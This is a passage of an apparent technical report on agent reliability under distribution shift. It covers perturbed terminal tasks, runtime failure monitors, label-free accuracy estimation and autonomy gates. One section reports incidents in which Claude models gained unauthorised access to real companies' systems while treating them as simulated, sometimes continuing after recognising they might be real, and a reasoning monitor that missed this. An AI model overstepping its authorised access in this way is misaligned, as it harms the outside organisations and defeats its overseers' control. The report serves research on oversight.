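A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customers' requests knows that part of the training data and can compare it with later requests. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) tested such comparisons in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using a public collection of real requests to OpenAI's models. They fine-tuned three small models on requests from one period, user group or place, and tested them on requests from another. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from a model fine-tuned on the new kind of request.

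They measured the shift with MAUVE, which compares how two collections of text are distributed among clusters of similar texts. Its scores range from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean greater similarity.

| Difference between training and test requests | Similarity (MAUVE) | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | – | – |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
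| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

MAUVE measured a slightly smaller change between user groups than over time, but the models lost to their rivals about twice as often after the change of user group. The test design may partly explain this. In the comparisons over time, the rival model learned from all requests up to the test month, including the months the first model had learned from. In the other comparisons, it learned only from the new group or place. Within the comparisons over time, similarity fell and losses rose as the gap between training and testing grew, so MAUVE may be more useful for tracking one kind of change than for comparing different kinds.

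Perplexity stayed closer to its value for random samples. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that the models' original training covered so much text that few requests were unfamiliar. Losing a comparison is also less serious than failing a task, because the losing answer may still be usable.

### Breaking an assumption behind a successful run

Researchers can test an agent without knowing its training data if they start from a task it can already do. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied agents that type commands into a computer terminal. For example, an agent might complete a task by saving a file in a folder called "workspace". This strategy depends on the folder being writable, which the instructions don't guarantee. If the researchers make the folder read-only, the strategy fails, but the agent can still finish the task by restoring its write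 permission.

Their software, AGNI, creates such changes automatically, using GPT-5.5 at every stage. It first attempts the original task several times and keeps it if at least one attempt succeeds. It then lists the assumptions behind the strategies used in these attempts and proposes changes that would break one of those assumptions. A change may affect what the agent observes, how it can act, what it is allowed to do or how the environment responds. AGNI builds the changed environment but does not change the instructions or the grading program.

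After changing a task, AGNI writes a solution adapted to the change and keeps the change only if that solution passes and the original one fails. GPT-5.5 must also solve the changed task at least once without seeing the solution. AGNI then examines the successful attempts to confirm that the agent encountered the change and adapted to it, and rejects the task if any attempt tricked the grading program.

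Singh and colleagues built 345 pairs of original and changed tasks this way, from three existing task sets, Endless Terminals, TB-Lite and Terminal-Bench 2. The assumptions came from GPT-5.5's attempts but were relevant to other models too. Agents interacted with the changed part of the environment in at least 90.7% of runs, and no more than 2.7% of runs succeeded by avoiding it.

### How far success fell

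Each cell below gives the success rate in the original environment, then in the changed one. The difference is the adaptation gap.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% → 74.5% | 93.2% → 71.7% | 88.8% → 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% → 61.9% | 65.0% → 39.5% | 75.9% → 46.6% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% → 74.7% | 83.6% → 58.3% | 73.8% → 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% → 74.2% | 70.2% → 49.3% | 66.0% → 54.0% |
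| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% → 29.4% | 52.7% → 17.6% | 28.0% → 13.3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% → 35.5% | 48.3% → 16.6% | 40.0% → 16.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% → 23.6% | 32.4% → 10.3% | 21.1% → 6.9% |
| Average | 84.1% → 53.4% | 63.6% → 37.6% | 56.2% → 39.8% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original environment doesn't reliably predict success in the changed one. When the environment changed, GPT-5.4-mini fell from second place to fourth on Endless Terminals and also fell two places on Terminal-Bench 2, but the order of the models on TB-Lite stayed the same. An operator who chose the model with the best original score would have picked GPT-5.5 each time, and would have lost at most 0.2 percentage points by that choice.

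The original scores predicted the drop in success rate less well. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini lost 32.6 points and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 15.1, although their original scores were only about five points apart. An operator who needs a 70% success rate would have accepted both models in the original environment but only DeepSeek-V4-Flash after the changes.

The adaptation gap can mislead an operator who doesn't also check the agent's original success rate. On Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.5 lost about a tenth of its original success and Mistral-Large-3 lost about two-thirds, even though their gaps looked fairly similar, at 9.1 and 14.3 points. Mistral-Large-3 lost a larger share because it started with a much lower success rate.

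These figures also don't estimate how much an agent would lose on an average new computer, because AGNI discards harmless changes and many differences between real computers don't matter to the task. Agents lost much less in WorkWorlds, where Hua and Lian only added files. AGNI's selection probably also favours GPT-5.5, since it kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved in both versions.

More reasoning before each action usually helped. When GPT-5.4-mini went from low to high reasoning effort, its success rate in the changed version of Endless Terminals rose from 41.5% to 61.9%. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, with 74.7%, and fell to 70.8% at high effort. The measured gap therefore applies to a model at particular settings, and an operator who lowers the reasoning effort to save money needs to measure it again. Newer models have appeared since these tests, so the scores probably no longer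 show what the best agents can do.

### From recognising a change to revising the plan

An agent may fail because it doesn't know what has changed or because it can't cope with the change. To separate these causes, Singh and colleagues added a description of the change to the instructions, without advice on how to respond. On Endless Terminals, this recovered 71.7% of the adaptation gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. An operator who knows that a tool or folder has changed can therefore prevent many failures by telling the agent. The rest of the gap remained even though the agents had been told about the change.

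Without this help, many agents recognised that something was wrong but got no further. Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the runs turn by turn and label how the agent handled the change. The table also shows the final success rates from the same task set.

| Share of runs in which the agent | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed its cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
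| Revised its strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

The two models recognised changes equally often, but Grok-4.20 failed to find the cause in almost a third of the runs where it recognised a change. Weaker models more often retried an approach that had already failed. They also gave up sooner, adding less than one turn on average when the environment changed, compared with 1.4 to 2.2 for the stronger models. GPT-5.5 labelled both its own runs and those of the other models, which could have biased the comparison. However, the success rates come from the grading programs and differ just as widely.

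In about 80% of these runs, the agent had already recognised the change, so a novelty detector that only raises an alarm would have been redundant. It could help in the other 20%. For an agent like Grok-4.20, a message that identifies the cause would probably be more useful.

### Training on changed environments

Singh and colleagues also tried to train agents to adapt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with two reinforcement-learning methods, GRPO and ECHO. Some versions trained only on ordinary tasks. Others trained on an equal mix of ordinary tasks and tasks with changed environments. In some of these mixes, the changed tasks were altered versions of the ordinary ones, and in others they were different tasks. All results below are for Endless Terminals tasks that the model had not trained on.

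| Training | Original environment | Changed environment | Adaptation gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
| ECHO, ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 |
| GRPO, half changed, different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 |
| GRPO, half changed, same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |
| GRPO, same tasks, with stated intentions | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 |

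Ordinary training with GRPO helped much more in the original environment than in the changed one, so the gap between them widened. Adding changed environments to the training more than doubled success in them without harming performance on the original tasks. In the last version, the model also had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying, which raised success further. Extra rewards for particular patterns of these labels added at most one point, and one of them cut success in changed environments to 25.1%.

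ECHO came close to the first two mixed versions in changed environments, although it had trained only on ordinary tasks. A better general training method may therefore provide much of the benefit. Singh and colleagues did not report results for ECHO trained in changed environments in the same comparison, so it's unclear how much more the two approaches would help together than either would alone.

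AGNI produced the changes used in both training and testing, so the model may have learned the kinds of change that AGNI tends to make. The absolute gain on TB-Lite was much smaller, with success in changed environments rising from 2.7% to 5.0%. Singh and colleagues caution that their tests involve one change at a time and don't establish that agents adapt reliably in very long tasks or open-ended deployment.

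### Monitors trained on healthy runs

An operator may also want an outside monitor that raises an alarm during a run. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built monitors that learn only from successful runs, much like the dynamics detectors for robots. The main one describes each step with at least 43 numbers representing the agent's text, its choice of action, its uncertainty about its words and the time it took. A small network predicts the next step's numbers, and CUSUM turns the prediction errors into alarms. This takes less than a millisecond per step, whereas a second language model that judged every step would cost more than the agent itself.

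Dubey inserted failures into live runs and measured how many the monitor caught. The results varied widely across nine collections of runs, which used different models, tools and software.

| Inserted failure | Share detected, from worst to best collection |
|---|---|
| Repeating the same actions | 48% to 100% |
| A series of tool errors | 17% to 100% |
| Malformed data from a tool | 5% to 50% |
| A wrong document | 0% to 20% |

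The monitor caught 66% to 86% of sudden changes of goal in four of the five collections that contained them. It was best at detecting changes in the agent's behaviour and often missed wrong information that left the behaviour unchanged. Adding measurements of the content that tools return, such as a document's relevance to the query, raised detection of corrupted content from 28% to 59%.

The prediction network needs time to gather evidence. When a run continued for at least nine steps after the failure began, the network's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher than that of a simpler monitor based on Mahalanobis distance. With three steps or fewer, the advantage was nine points. In a collection of failed runs from another project, 61% ended within three steps of the failure, and the network caught 4.8% of failures at a threshold intended to give a 5% false-alarm rate.

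The monitor did barely better than chance when the language model changed. Dubey fitted it to healthy runs of a Qwen model and applied it to a Llama model that had the same tasks and tools. Its AUROC was 0.527, and it raised alarms in 75% of healthy runs. Refitting it to healthy runs of the Llama model raised the AUROC to 0.885. The monitor had flagged healthy runs because the agent was unfamiliar, even though the deployment environment hadn't changed.

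Dubey concludes that the healthy runs must come from the exact conditions of deployment, including the same tools and settings. This is a serious obstacle in a new environment, because the monitor can't work until the operator has successful runs from there, and someone has to check those first runs by other means.

The monitors also did poorly on failures that arose naturally. Dubey ran an agent 30 times at a setting that makes its output more random, and 11 runs failed. In seven, the agent stopped without giving an answer. The monitor missed two of three invented figures and ranked the failed runs no higher than the healthy ones. A short program that checked for a missing final answer caught all seven silent failures.

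### Rule checks and repair

Simple rules worked better than the monitor when the correct result could be calculated. One rule recomputes the total in the agent's answer from the data its tools returned, and another checks that the agent made every required tool call. For a booking agent, a similar rule could compare the amount charged with the fare on the confirmation page.

On the same runs, the two rules together caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms in 11 of the healthy runs. Dubey had written the rules after inspecting failures from that set, so a later set of 120 runs is the fairer test. On those runs, the rules caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms. They also worked on a different model without adjustment.

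When a rule flagged a run, Dubey's system returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts and let it continue from there. An agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt by luck, so Dubey compared sending the agent different messages with only retrying.

| What the agent received before the second attempt | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% |
| An instruction to check its work | 36% |
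| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| The failed check and the values it found | 36% |

Telling the agent which check had failed raised success from 52% to 73% over all 120 runs and didn't make any correct run incorrect. Adding more detail didn't help further, even though the detailed message often contained the right total. Only the result for naming the check remains statistically significant after correction for the number of messages tested, so the ranking of the other messages is uncertain.

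This kind of repair suits mistakes in the agent's own work. If a tool is broken, trying again gives the same broken result, and Dubey's system then hands the problem over or ends the run. The changes that Singh and colleagues made also persist, so an agent that returns to an earlier step has to choose a different strategy.

### Mistaking a real environment for a simulation

An agent's instructions can also lead it to treat a new environment as a familiar one. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described a fictional exercise without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet.

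In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of that evidence on its own, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model clearly identified the evidence as real for only about 1% of its actions, treated it as part of the simulation for 72%, and didn't address the question for the rest.

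Comparing 79% with 1% somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each output was real, while nobody asked the model during the incident. But in the 72% of cases, the model did interpret the evidence, mostly wrongly. Checking each observation without the agent's earlier reasoning might therefore catch this error. To judge how useful this would be, an operator would also need to know how often such a check misclassifies a simulation as a real system.

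Recognising evidence that the system was real did not always stop the model. Anthropic replayed the run from just before the model committed to a harmful plan, and added signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted against the target about as often. It abandoned that route only after a plain statement that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

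A reminder of which systems were part of the exercise stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, and in 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. A warning at the start of a long task may therefore have little effect by the time it is needed.

The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model tested whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised its error, but continued in most of Anthropic's replays.

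Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's mistaken reasoning also led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

In a simulated version of the incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for the older Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems. Engineers can check whether a test machine has internet access without relying on the agent's judgement, and Anthropic believes that isolating the machines as intended would have prevented the incidents.

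## Predicting performance in the new environment without labels

An operator who learns that a warehouse is unfamiliar still has to find out how often the robot will fail there. An engineer could count the robot's mistakes if images from the new building came with correct answers, or labels. But labels take time and money, and some arrive too late to help. A bank, for example, may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults. Several methods therefore estimate the error rate from unlabelled data, using the model's confidence and its record in the old environment.

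### From confidence to an error rate

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the classifier's average confidence. A classifier is calibrated if 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. Its average confidence then equals its accuracy. Neural networks are usually overconfident, so this estimate tends to be too high.

The difference-of-confidences method corrects for overconfidence measured in the old environment. Suppose the robot's classifier averaged 95% confidence in the old warehouse but was right about only 92% of images, so it was overconfident by 3 points. In the new warehouse, dim lamps lower its average confidence to 88%. The engineer subtracts the same 3 points and predicts 85% accuracy.

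Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, counts uncertain answers instead of averaging confidence. The classifier was wrong about 80 of 1,000 labelled images from the old warehouse. The engineer sorts those images by confidence and places a threshold just above the 80th lowest, so that 8% of them fall below it. If this threshold is 0.70 and 190 of 1,000 unlabelled images from the new warehouse fall below it, the estimated error rate there is 19%.

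The images below the threshold need not be the ones the classifier got wrong. In the old warehouse, it might have been right on 40 of the 80 images below the threshold and wrong on 40 images above it. The estimate is accurate as long as these two groups are also equal in size in the new warehouse.

Confident mistakes make the number of images below the threshold differ from the number of errors. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 new images show an unfamiliar trolley, which the classifier labels as a shelf with 95% confidence. The other 850 resemble the old images, so 8% of them (68) fall below the threshold and the same number are wrong.

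| Estimate of the error rate | Dim lamps | Unfamiliar trolleys |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12% | 5% |
| Difference of confidences | 15% | 8% |
| ATC | 19% | 6.8% |
| True error rate | Unknown without labels | 21.8% |

With the trolleys, ATC predicts fewer errors than in the old warehouse, although the true error rate has nearly tripled. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* that models often assign high confidence to wrong answers after a shift, so average confidence tends to overstate performance. ATC is less sensitive to extreme confidence values, but it also fails if the relationship between confidence and mistakes changes.

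Another approach is to train a second classifier and treat disagreement between the two as a sign of error. But two classifiers trained on the same data often make the same mistakes, and this method misses those.

### A test for a drop in accuracy

An operator may only need to know whether accuracy has fallen by more than an acceptable margin. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) presents a hypothesis test for this. The developer trains a small statistical model on labelled familiar data to estimate the probability that each of the classifier's answers is correct. The model's inputs are 12 numbers calculated from the classifier's output, including confidence and the energy score. Averaging the estimated probabilities gives one accuracy estimate for the original test data and another for the new, unlabelled data.

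The test starts from the presumption that accuracy has fallen by more than the margin *m*. It approves the classifier only if the data make this unlikely, according to

*t* = (*a*_new + *m* − *a*_test) / √(*s*²_test/*n*_test + *s*²_new/*n*_new),

where *n* is the number of images in each set and *s* is the standard deviation of their estimated probabilities. For large samples and a 5% limit on wrong approvals, *t* must exceed about 1.64. Any other result is "inconclusive", which may mean that accuracy has fallen or that there is too little data.

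Suppose the estimated accuracy is 92% on the test data and 90% in the new warehouse, the margin is 5 points, and both standard deviations are 0.2. With 1,000 images in each set, *t* is 3.4 and the classifier passes. With 100 in each, *t* is 1.1 and the result is inconclusive.

The 5% limit on wrong approvals holds only if the estimated probabilities are correct on average in both places. If they overstate accuracy in the new warehouse by 4 points, the real accuracy there is 86%. The drop is then 6 points, which exceeds the 5-point margin, but the test on 1,000 images still approves the classifier. Pouget and colleagues suggest labelling a small sample of the new data to measure the overestimate, then reducing the margin by that amount. With a margin of 1 point, the test correctly gives an inconclusive result. They say nobody can guarantee a limit on wrong approvals without some knowledge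 of the overestimate.

They tested the filter on satellite photographs, microscope images of cells and online comments. They applied no correction and set the margin to zero, so any drop in accuracy made a dataset unsuitable.

| New data | Correct decisions | Unsuitable datasets wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images from the training years | 81.8% | 2.7% |
| Satellite images from later years | 91.9% | 1.8% |
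| Cell images from the training experiments | 100% | 0% |
| Cell images from new experiments | 97.5% | 3.1% |
| Comments, grouped by the people they mention | 93.3% | 0.2% |

On satellite images, accuracy fell by more than 3 points in about 8,400 of nearly 29,000 comparisons, and the filter approved the classifier in none of those cases. But all the comparisons used the same three trained models and 46 overlapping groups of images, so they cover far fewer than 29,000 distinct environments.

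A margin of zero also makes the task easier. Pouget and colleagues found that the estimates understated large drops in accuracy but usually got the direction right, and with a margin of zero only the direction matters. With a margin of 5 points, a real drop of 7 could look like a drop of 4 and pass. When they tried that margin on satellite images, the filter made more wrong approvals unless they calibrated it with labels from the new data.

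Approval also applies only to average accuracy. On satellite images from 2016 and 2017, the classifier correctly labeled about 56% of images from Europe and 34% of those from Africa. A single decision for the whole collection would hide that difference. Pouget and colleagues say that the filter isn't designed for safety-critical uses in which every case has to go well.

### Estimation errors by type of shift

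*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) compares estimates with true performance on ordinary photographs and medical images. It also presents MOVAL, a tool that sets a separate correction for each class. This helps because a classifier that trained mostly on pallets may be overconfident when it answers "pallet" and underconfident when it answers "person". MOVAL then averages the results of three estimation methods.

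The table gives the average estimation error in percentage points. The methods estimated accuracy for photographs and skin lesions, and the Dice score for scans. The Dice score measures how well the model's outline of an organ or lesion overlaps with an expert's.

| Images and type of shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 95 artificial corruptions | 32.6 | 11.7 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
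| The same, with only the two rarest classes | 57.0 | 36.1 | 23.1 | – |
| Skin lesions, seven other collections | 20.8 | 15.3 | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| Heart scans, 65 artificial changes | 17.8 | 17.4 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Heart scans, four other sites | 15.9 | 15.5 | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| Brain lesions, 83 artificial changes | 23.2 | 23.1 | 15.3 | 2.1 |
| Brain lesions, 12 other scanners | 51.8 | 51.7 | 40.5 | 25.5 |

On brain scans, MOVAL's performance estimates were off by about 2 points after artificial changes such as added noise, but by more than 25 points when the scans came from other scanners. On heart scans, its estimates were slightly more accurate for the real shifts than for the artificial ones. An engineer who has tested an estimator only on artificial changes therefore can't tell how accurate it will be at a real site.

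A change in how often each class appears also caused large errors. ATC's error on photographs rose from 4.1 to 23.1 points when the new data contained only the two rarest classes. Using a separate threshold for each class reduced the error to 15.7 points.

MOVAL's own figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the team chose a different combination of methods for each task. On the 12 other scanners, one individual method beat the combination, with an error of 16.8 points, but an operator without labels could not have known which method that was. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues advise operators to label a small sample if the shift may be severe, and to treat strong disagreement between estimates as a warning.

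Combining a model's answers with those of a much more broadly trained model improves performance estimates only a little. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, did this with a classifier and CLIP, a general vision-language model. Across 18 datasets, their average estimation error was 6.53 points, compared with 6.72 for the best existing method. For a robot that is wrong 8% of the time, an error of that size could put the estimated error rate at 1.5% or 14.5%.

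### Population changes and faulty data

Importance weighting estimates the error rate in the new environment by reweighting labeled data from the old one. Suppose the robot was wrong about 20% of images from the evening rush and 5% of others, and rush images made up 10% of the total in the old warehouse but make up 40% in the new one. The engineer multiplies the weight of each old rush image by four and the weight of every other old image by two-thirds, which raises the estimated error rate from 6.5% to 11%. This works if the robot's error rate on each kind of image stays the same and the old data includes every kind of situation in the new building. If the old data has no images of ramps, for example, reweighting can't account for the robot's errors on them.

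A data fault can make importance weighting fail even when every value looks familiar. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. Subscribers who listen less are more likely to leave. But if the software fails to match subscribers to their listening records and fills in zeros, the data show a drop in activity although nobody's behaviour has changed. Importance weighting then gives more weight to past subscribers who really were inactive, so it predicts the model's performance for the wrong group of subscribers.

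Leest and colleagues compared it with optimal transport, which matches new records to old ones and keeps the old labels, as if only the way the data is recorded had changed. The table shows how far each estimate was from the model's true F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| What changed | Assuming the old score still holds | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
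| Half the records lost their activity data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked only for the kind of change it assumes. When both kinds of change happened together, the old score was a better estimate of performance in the new environment than either method's prediction.

Leest and colleagues therefore separate the two changes. Engineers use system logs to identify the fault, reproduce it in the old labelled data and run the model on the damaged records. They then apply importance weighting based only on values that the fault didn't affect. For the robot with a band of noise across its camera image, an engineer could add the same noise to old labelled images and count the new mistakes.

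On 12 public datasets with simulated missing data, this combined method's estimates differed from the true accuracy by an average of 1.70 points, compared with 2.55 for importance weighting alone and 3.38 for the old score. On the streaming data, the errors were 2.95, 4.87 and 13.45 points. The researchers had created the faults in these tests, so they knew exactly what to reproduce. The errors grew when they introduced four faults at once and left some out of the calculation.

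They also followed the streaming model through 12 weeks in which they added five faults. In week 6, many records were missing profile data, but restoring it would have improved the model very little. A change in how the software recorded payment types did more damage. As in the CartPole experiments, the size of a change was a poor predictor of how much harm it did.

In week 8, the model's performance dropped sharply and the combined method missed it. The share of subscribers who left had nearly doubled in a week, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish. The drop also occurred without the faults they had added, so those faults didn't cause it. Labels took 37 days to arrive, so an operator relying on the estimate would have learned of the problem more than a month late.

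### Why unlabelled data is not enough

However much these methods improve, they will always need an assumption about how correct answers relate to inputs. For example, two new warehouses could produce exactly the same 1,000 images, including the 150 images of the unfamiliar object that the classifier labels as shelves. In one warehouse, the object is a fixed rack, which the robot should treat as a shelf. In the other, it is a trolley that can roll into the aisle. The true error rate is 6.8% in the first warehouse and 21.8% in the second.

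An estimation method receives the same images, confidence values and old labels in both cases, so it has to produce the same estimate. Whatever that estimate is, it will be wrong by at least 7.5 points in one of the warehouses. More images wouldn't help, because they would be identical too.

Assuming covariate shift doesn't solve the problem either, because the old data contains no correct response to this object to carry over to the new building. The unknown term *λ* in the bound by Ben-David and colleagues reflects the same difficulty.

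Each method therefore depends on an assumption that unlabelled data can't confirm. ATC assumes that confidence and mistakes are still related in the same way, while importance weighting assumes that the correct answer for a given input hasn't changed and that the old data includes examples of every new situation. Zang and colleagues propose comparing a radar detector's outputs with the proportion of each class in its training data. This could reveal that the detector has started reporting targets everywhere, but a real increase in targets could look like the same fault.

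### A labelled trial on site

A trial in the new building, with someone checking the results, avoids this problem. The 3/*n* rule for unseen types of scenario also applies to failures. If an engineer sees no failures in *n* independent tasks, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

After 60 deliveries without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 5%, and after 300 it is 1%. If one delivery fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the engineer needs about 475 deliveries to show a rate below 1%. A good agent can also fail such a trial by bad luck. A robot with a true failure rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of completing 300 deliveries without a failure.

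Even a few labels can give as accurate an estimate of performance as methods that use none. If a classifier is wrong 20% of the time, an engineer who checks 25 randomly chosen images will misjudge its error rate by about 6 percentage points on average, roughly the same as the lowest average estimation error that Li, Zhao and colleagues reported. This comparison is rough because the datasets differ in difficulty, but it suggests that an operator who can check 100 cases should usually do so.

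A small sample is less useful for correcting the Suitability Filter. With 100 labelled images and an accuracy of 90%, the measured overestimate has a standard error of about 3 points, which is large compared with a 5-point margin. An engineer with those labels can also measure accuracy in the new building directly, without the filter.

Trials need many more deliveries when failures must be very rare. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 deliveries without a failure, or five months at 200 a day. Someone also has to prevent or accept the harm from any failure during the trials, and to decide separately what failure rate is acceptable.

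The 3/*n* limit also requires independent tasks that represent the robot's future work. Three hundred deliveries down one dry aisle on a quiet morning provide almost no evidence about the wet loading bay or the evening rush. The engineer should draw tasks at random from the whole working week and repeat the trial if the building or the robot's software changes. Between trials, estimates from unlabelled data can help the operator notice a decline, because updating them every day takes very little effort.

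### Agents that take many steps

These estimation methods suit models that give one answer to each input. Pouget and colleagues tested only classifiers; Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues tested classifiers and models that outline regions of an image; and Leest and colleagues tested predictions from tables of data. The travel-booking agent takes a series of actions, and each action affects its next input.

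Small errors in estimating an agent's accuracy on single steps become large errors in predicting its success on the whole task. Suppose a booking takes 20 steps and an estimator puts the agent's accuracy at 98% per step. If one mistake ruins the booking and mistakes are independent, the agent should succeed 67% of the time. If the estimate is 2 points too high, the real success rate is 44%. But if the true accuracy is 98% and the agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes, it succeeds 82% of the time. An engineer needs to know how often the agent recovers as well as how often it errs, and recovery may itself be harder in a new environment. Singh and colleagues found that agents that recognise a change equally often can still differ widely in success.

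Confidence is also harder to interpret, because a language model's token probabilities, like perplexity, don't show whether a button still works the same way. Many steps have no single correct answer to calibrate against, since an agent can search by date or by airline first and still book the right flight. An engineer can photograph a warehouse before the robot arrives, but most of the pages and errors an agent will encounter appear only once it starts working.

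One possible solution is to apply ATC to whole runs. An engineer would choose a measure such as the number of repeated actions or tool errors, then set a threshold so that the share of familiar runs beyond it equals the known failure rate. The share of runs beyond that threshold in the new environment would be the estimated failure rate there. Singh and colleagues' 345 pairs of original and changed tasks would be a good test, because the true success rate is known for both versions. The method would still miss an agent that confidently completes the wrong booking in the usual number of steps.

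The 3/*n* limit needs no such adaptation, because *n* is the number of completed tasks, however many steps each one takes. If an airline checks 300 randomly chosen bookings for the right passenger, flight and charge and finds no mistakes, it can put the failure rate for that kind of booking below 1%. It can't extend that limit to refunds, or to the same kind of booking after a website redesign.

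## Turning a novelty measurement into a limit on autonomy

An autonomy gate uses a novelty measurement to limit what an agent may do. When the score is high, a robot slows down, stops or waits for a person. None of the measurements described so far sets such a limit, so a detector can register a slippery floor while the robot carries on at full speed.

### The parts of a gate

An engineer who builds a gate has to choose a measurement, a threshold, an autonomy level for each side of the threshold, a fallback that takes over when the level drops, and a rule for restoring autonomy. The table gives one possible set of choices for each of two agents.

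| Part | Warehouse robot | Travel-booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Error in the predicted speed after braking | Difference between a click's expected and actual result |
| Threshold | Three standard deviations above the normal error | Any unexpected charge |
| Permitted level | Full speed below it, walking pace with a supervisor above it | Books alone below it, asks before each payment above it |
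| Fallback | Brake gently and stop | Stop clicking and call an employee |
| Restoring autonomy | A technician checks the floor, then the robot makes 20 normal stops | An employee confirms what the button does, then checks ten bookings |

*Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) recommends that engineers define the operational design domain and work out how unknown events could show up in the task before they choose a detector, a threshold and a fallback. The order matters because each detector finds only certain kinds of change.

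*Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (2024) gives a simple rule for restoring autonomy. An expert takes over when the novelty score is high and hands control back after a set number of consecutive familiar frames. This rule would fail on the slippery floor because a stopped robot no longer skids. Its prediction errors would return to normal, and the rule would restore full speed on the same floor.

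The survey *Physical AI* (2026) treats permission to move, the fallback and the decision to resume separately. In its example, a robot carrying a mug is not allowed to enter a restricted area, so it puts the mug down on a suitable surface. Before the robot proposes another move, it has to check that the area is clear, the mug is stable and the goal still makes sense.

### Before deployment and during operation

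A gate can act once, before the agent starts work, using distances, scenario coverage or a labelled trial to set the starting level of autonomy for the whole site. Engineers have days to investigate a surprising result, so a false alarm only delays deployment. But this gate can't respond to changes after that, such as someone polishing the floor a month later.

A gate that acts during operation relies on a detector and may make ten decisions a second. It can respond to the polished floor, but every false alarm interrupts the work, and a late alarm may be useless. The check before deployment can help set the detector's threshold, because the best threshold depends on how common novel cases will be, and a short recording from the new site is enough to estimate that roughly.

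### A threshold from two costs

Suppose a needless handover costs *c_h*, and a missed failure costs *c_m* more than a handover would have. If the agent will fail with probability *q*, letting it continue has an expected cost of *q* × *c_m*, and handing over has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *c_h*. The gate should therefore hand over when

*q* > *c_h* / (*c_h* + *c_m*).

If a needless handover takes two minutes of an employee's time and a missed failure takes 78 minutes more than a handover, the threshold is 2/(2 + 78), or 2.5%.

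In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) state the same rule in terms of the agent's chance of being right. If escalating to a person costs *c_l* and a wrong action costs *c_w*, the agent should escalate when that chance is below 1 − *c_l*/*c_w*, which here is 1 − 2/80 = 97.5%. They prove that this threshold gives the lowest expected cost if the agent's estimates are accurate. An agent that overestimates its chances by five percentage points will act whenever its true chance is above 92.5%, so it accepts a risk of failure of up to 7.5%, three times the intended limit of 2.5%.

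The rule assumes the person always prevents the failure. It also needs a probability of failure, which a novelty score doesn't provide. An engineer can estimate how often the agent fails at each score only from runs with known outcomes, and the new environment has none at first. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, by Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), presents a benchmark for a similar problem, in which an agent in a changed environment must decide when to yield control to an expert it never worked with during training.

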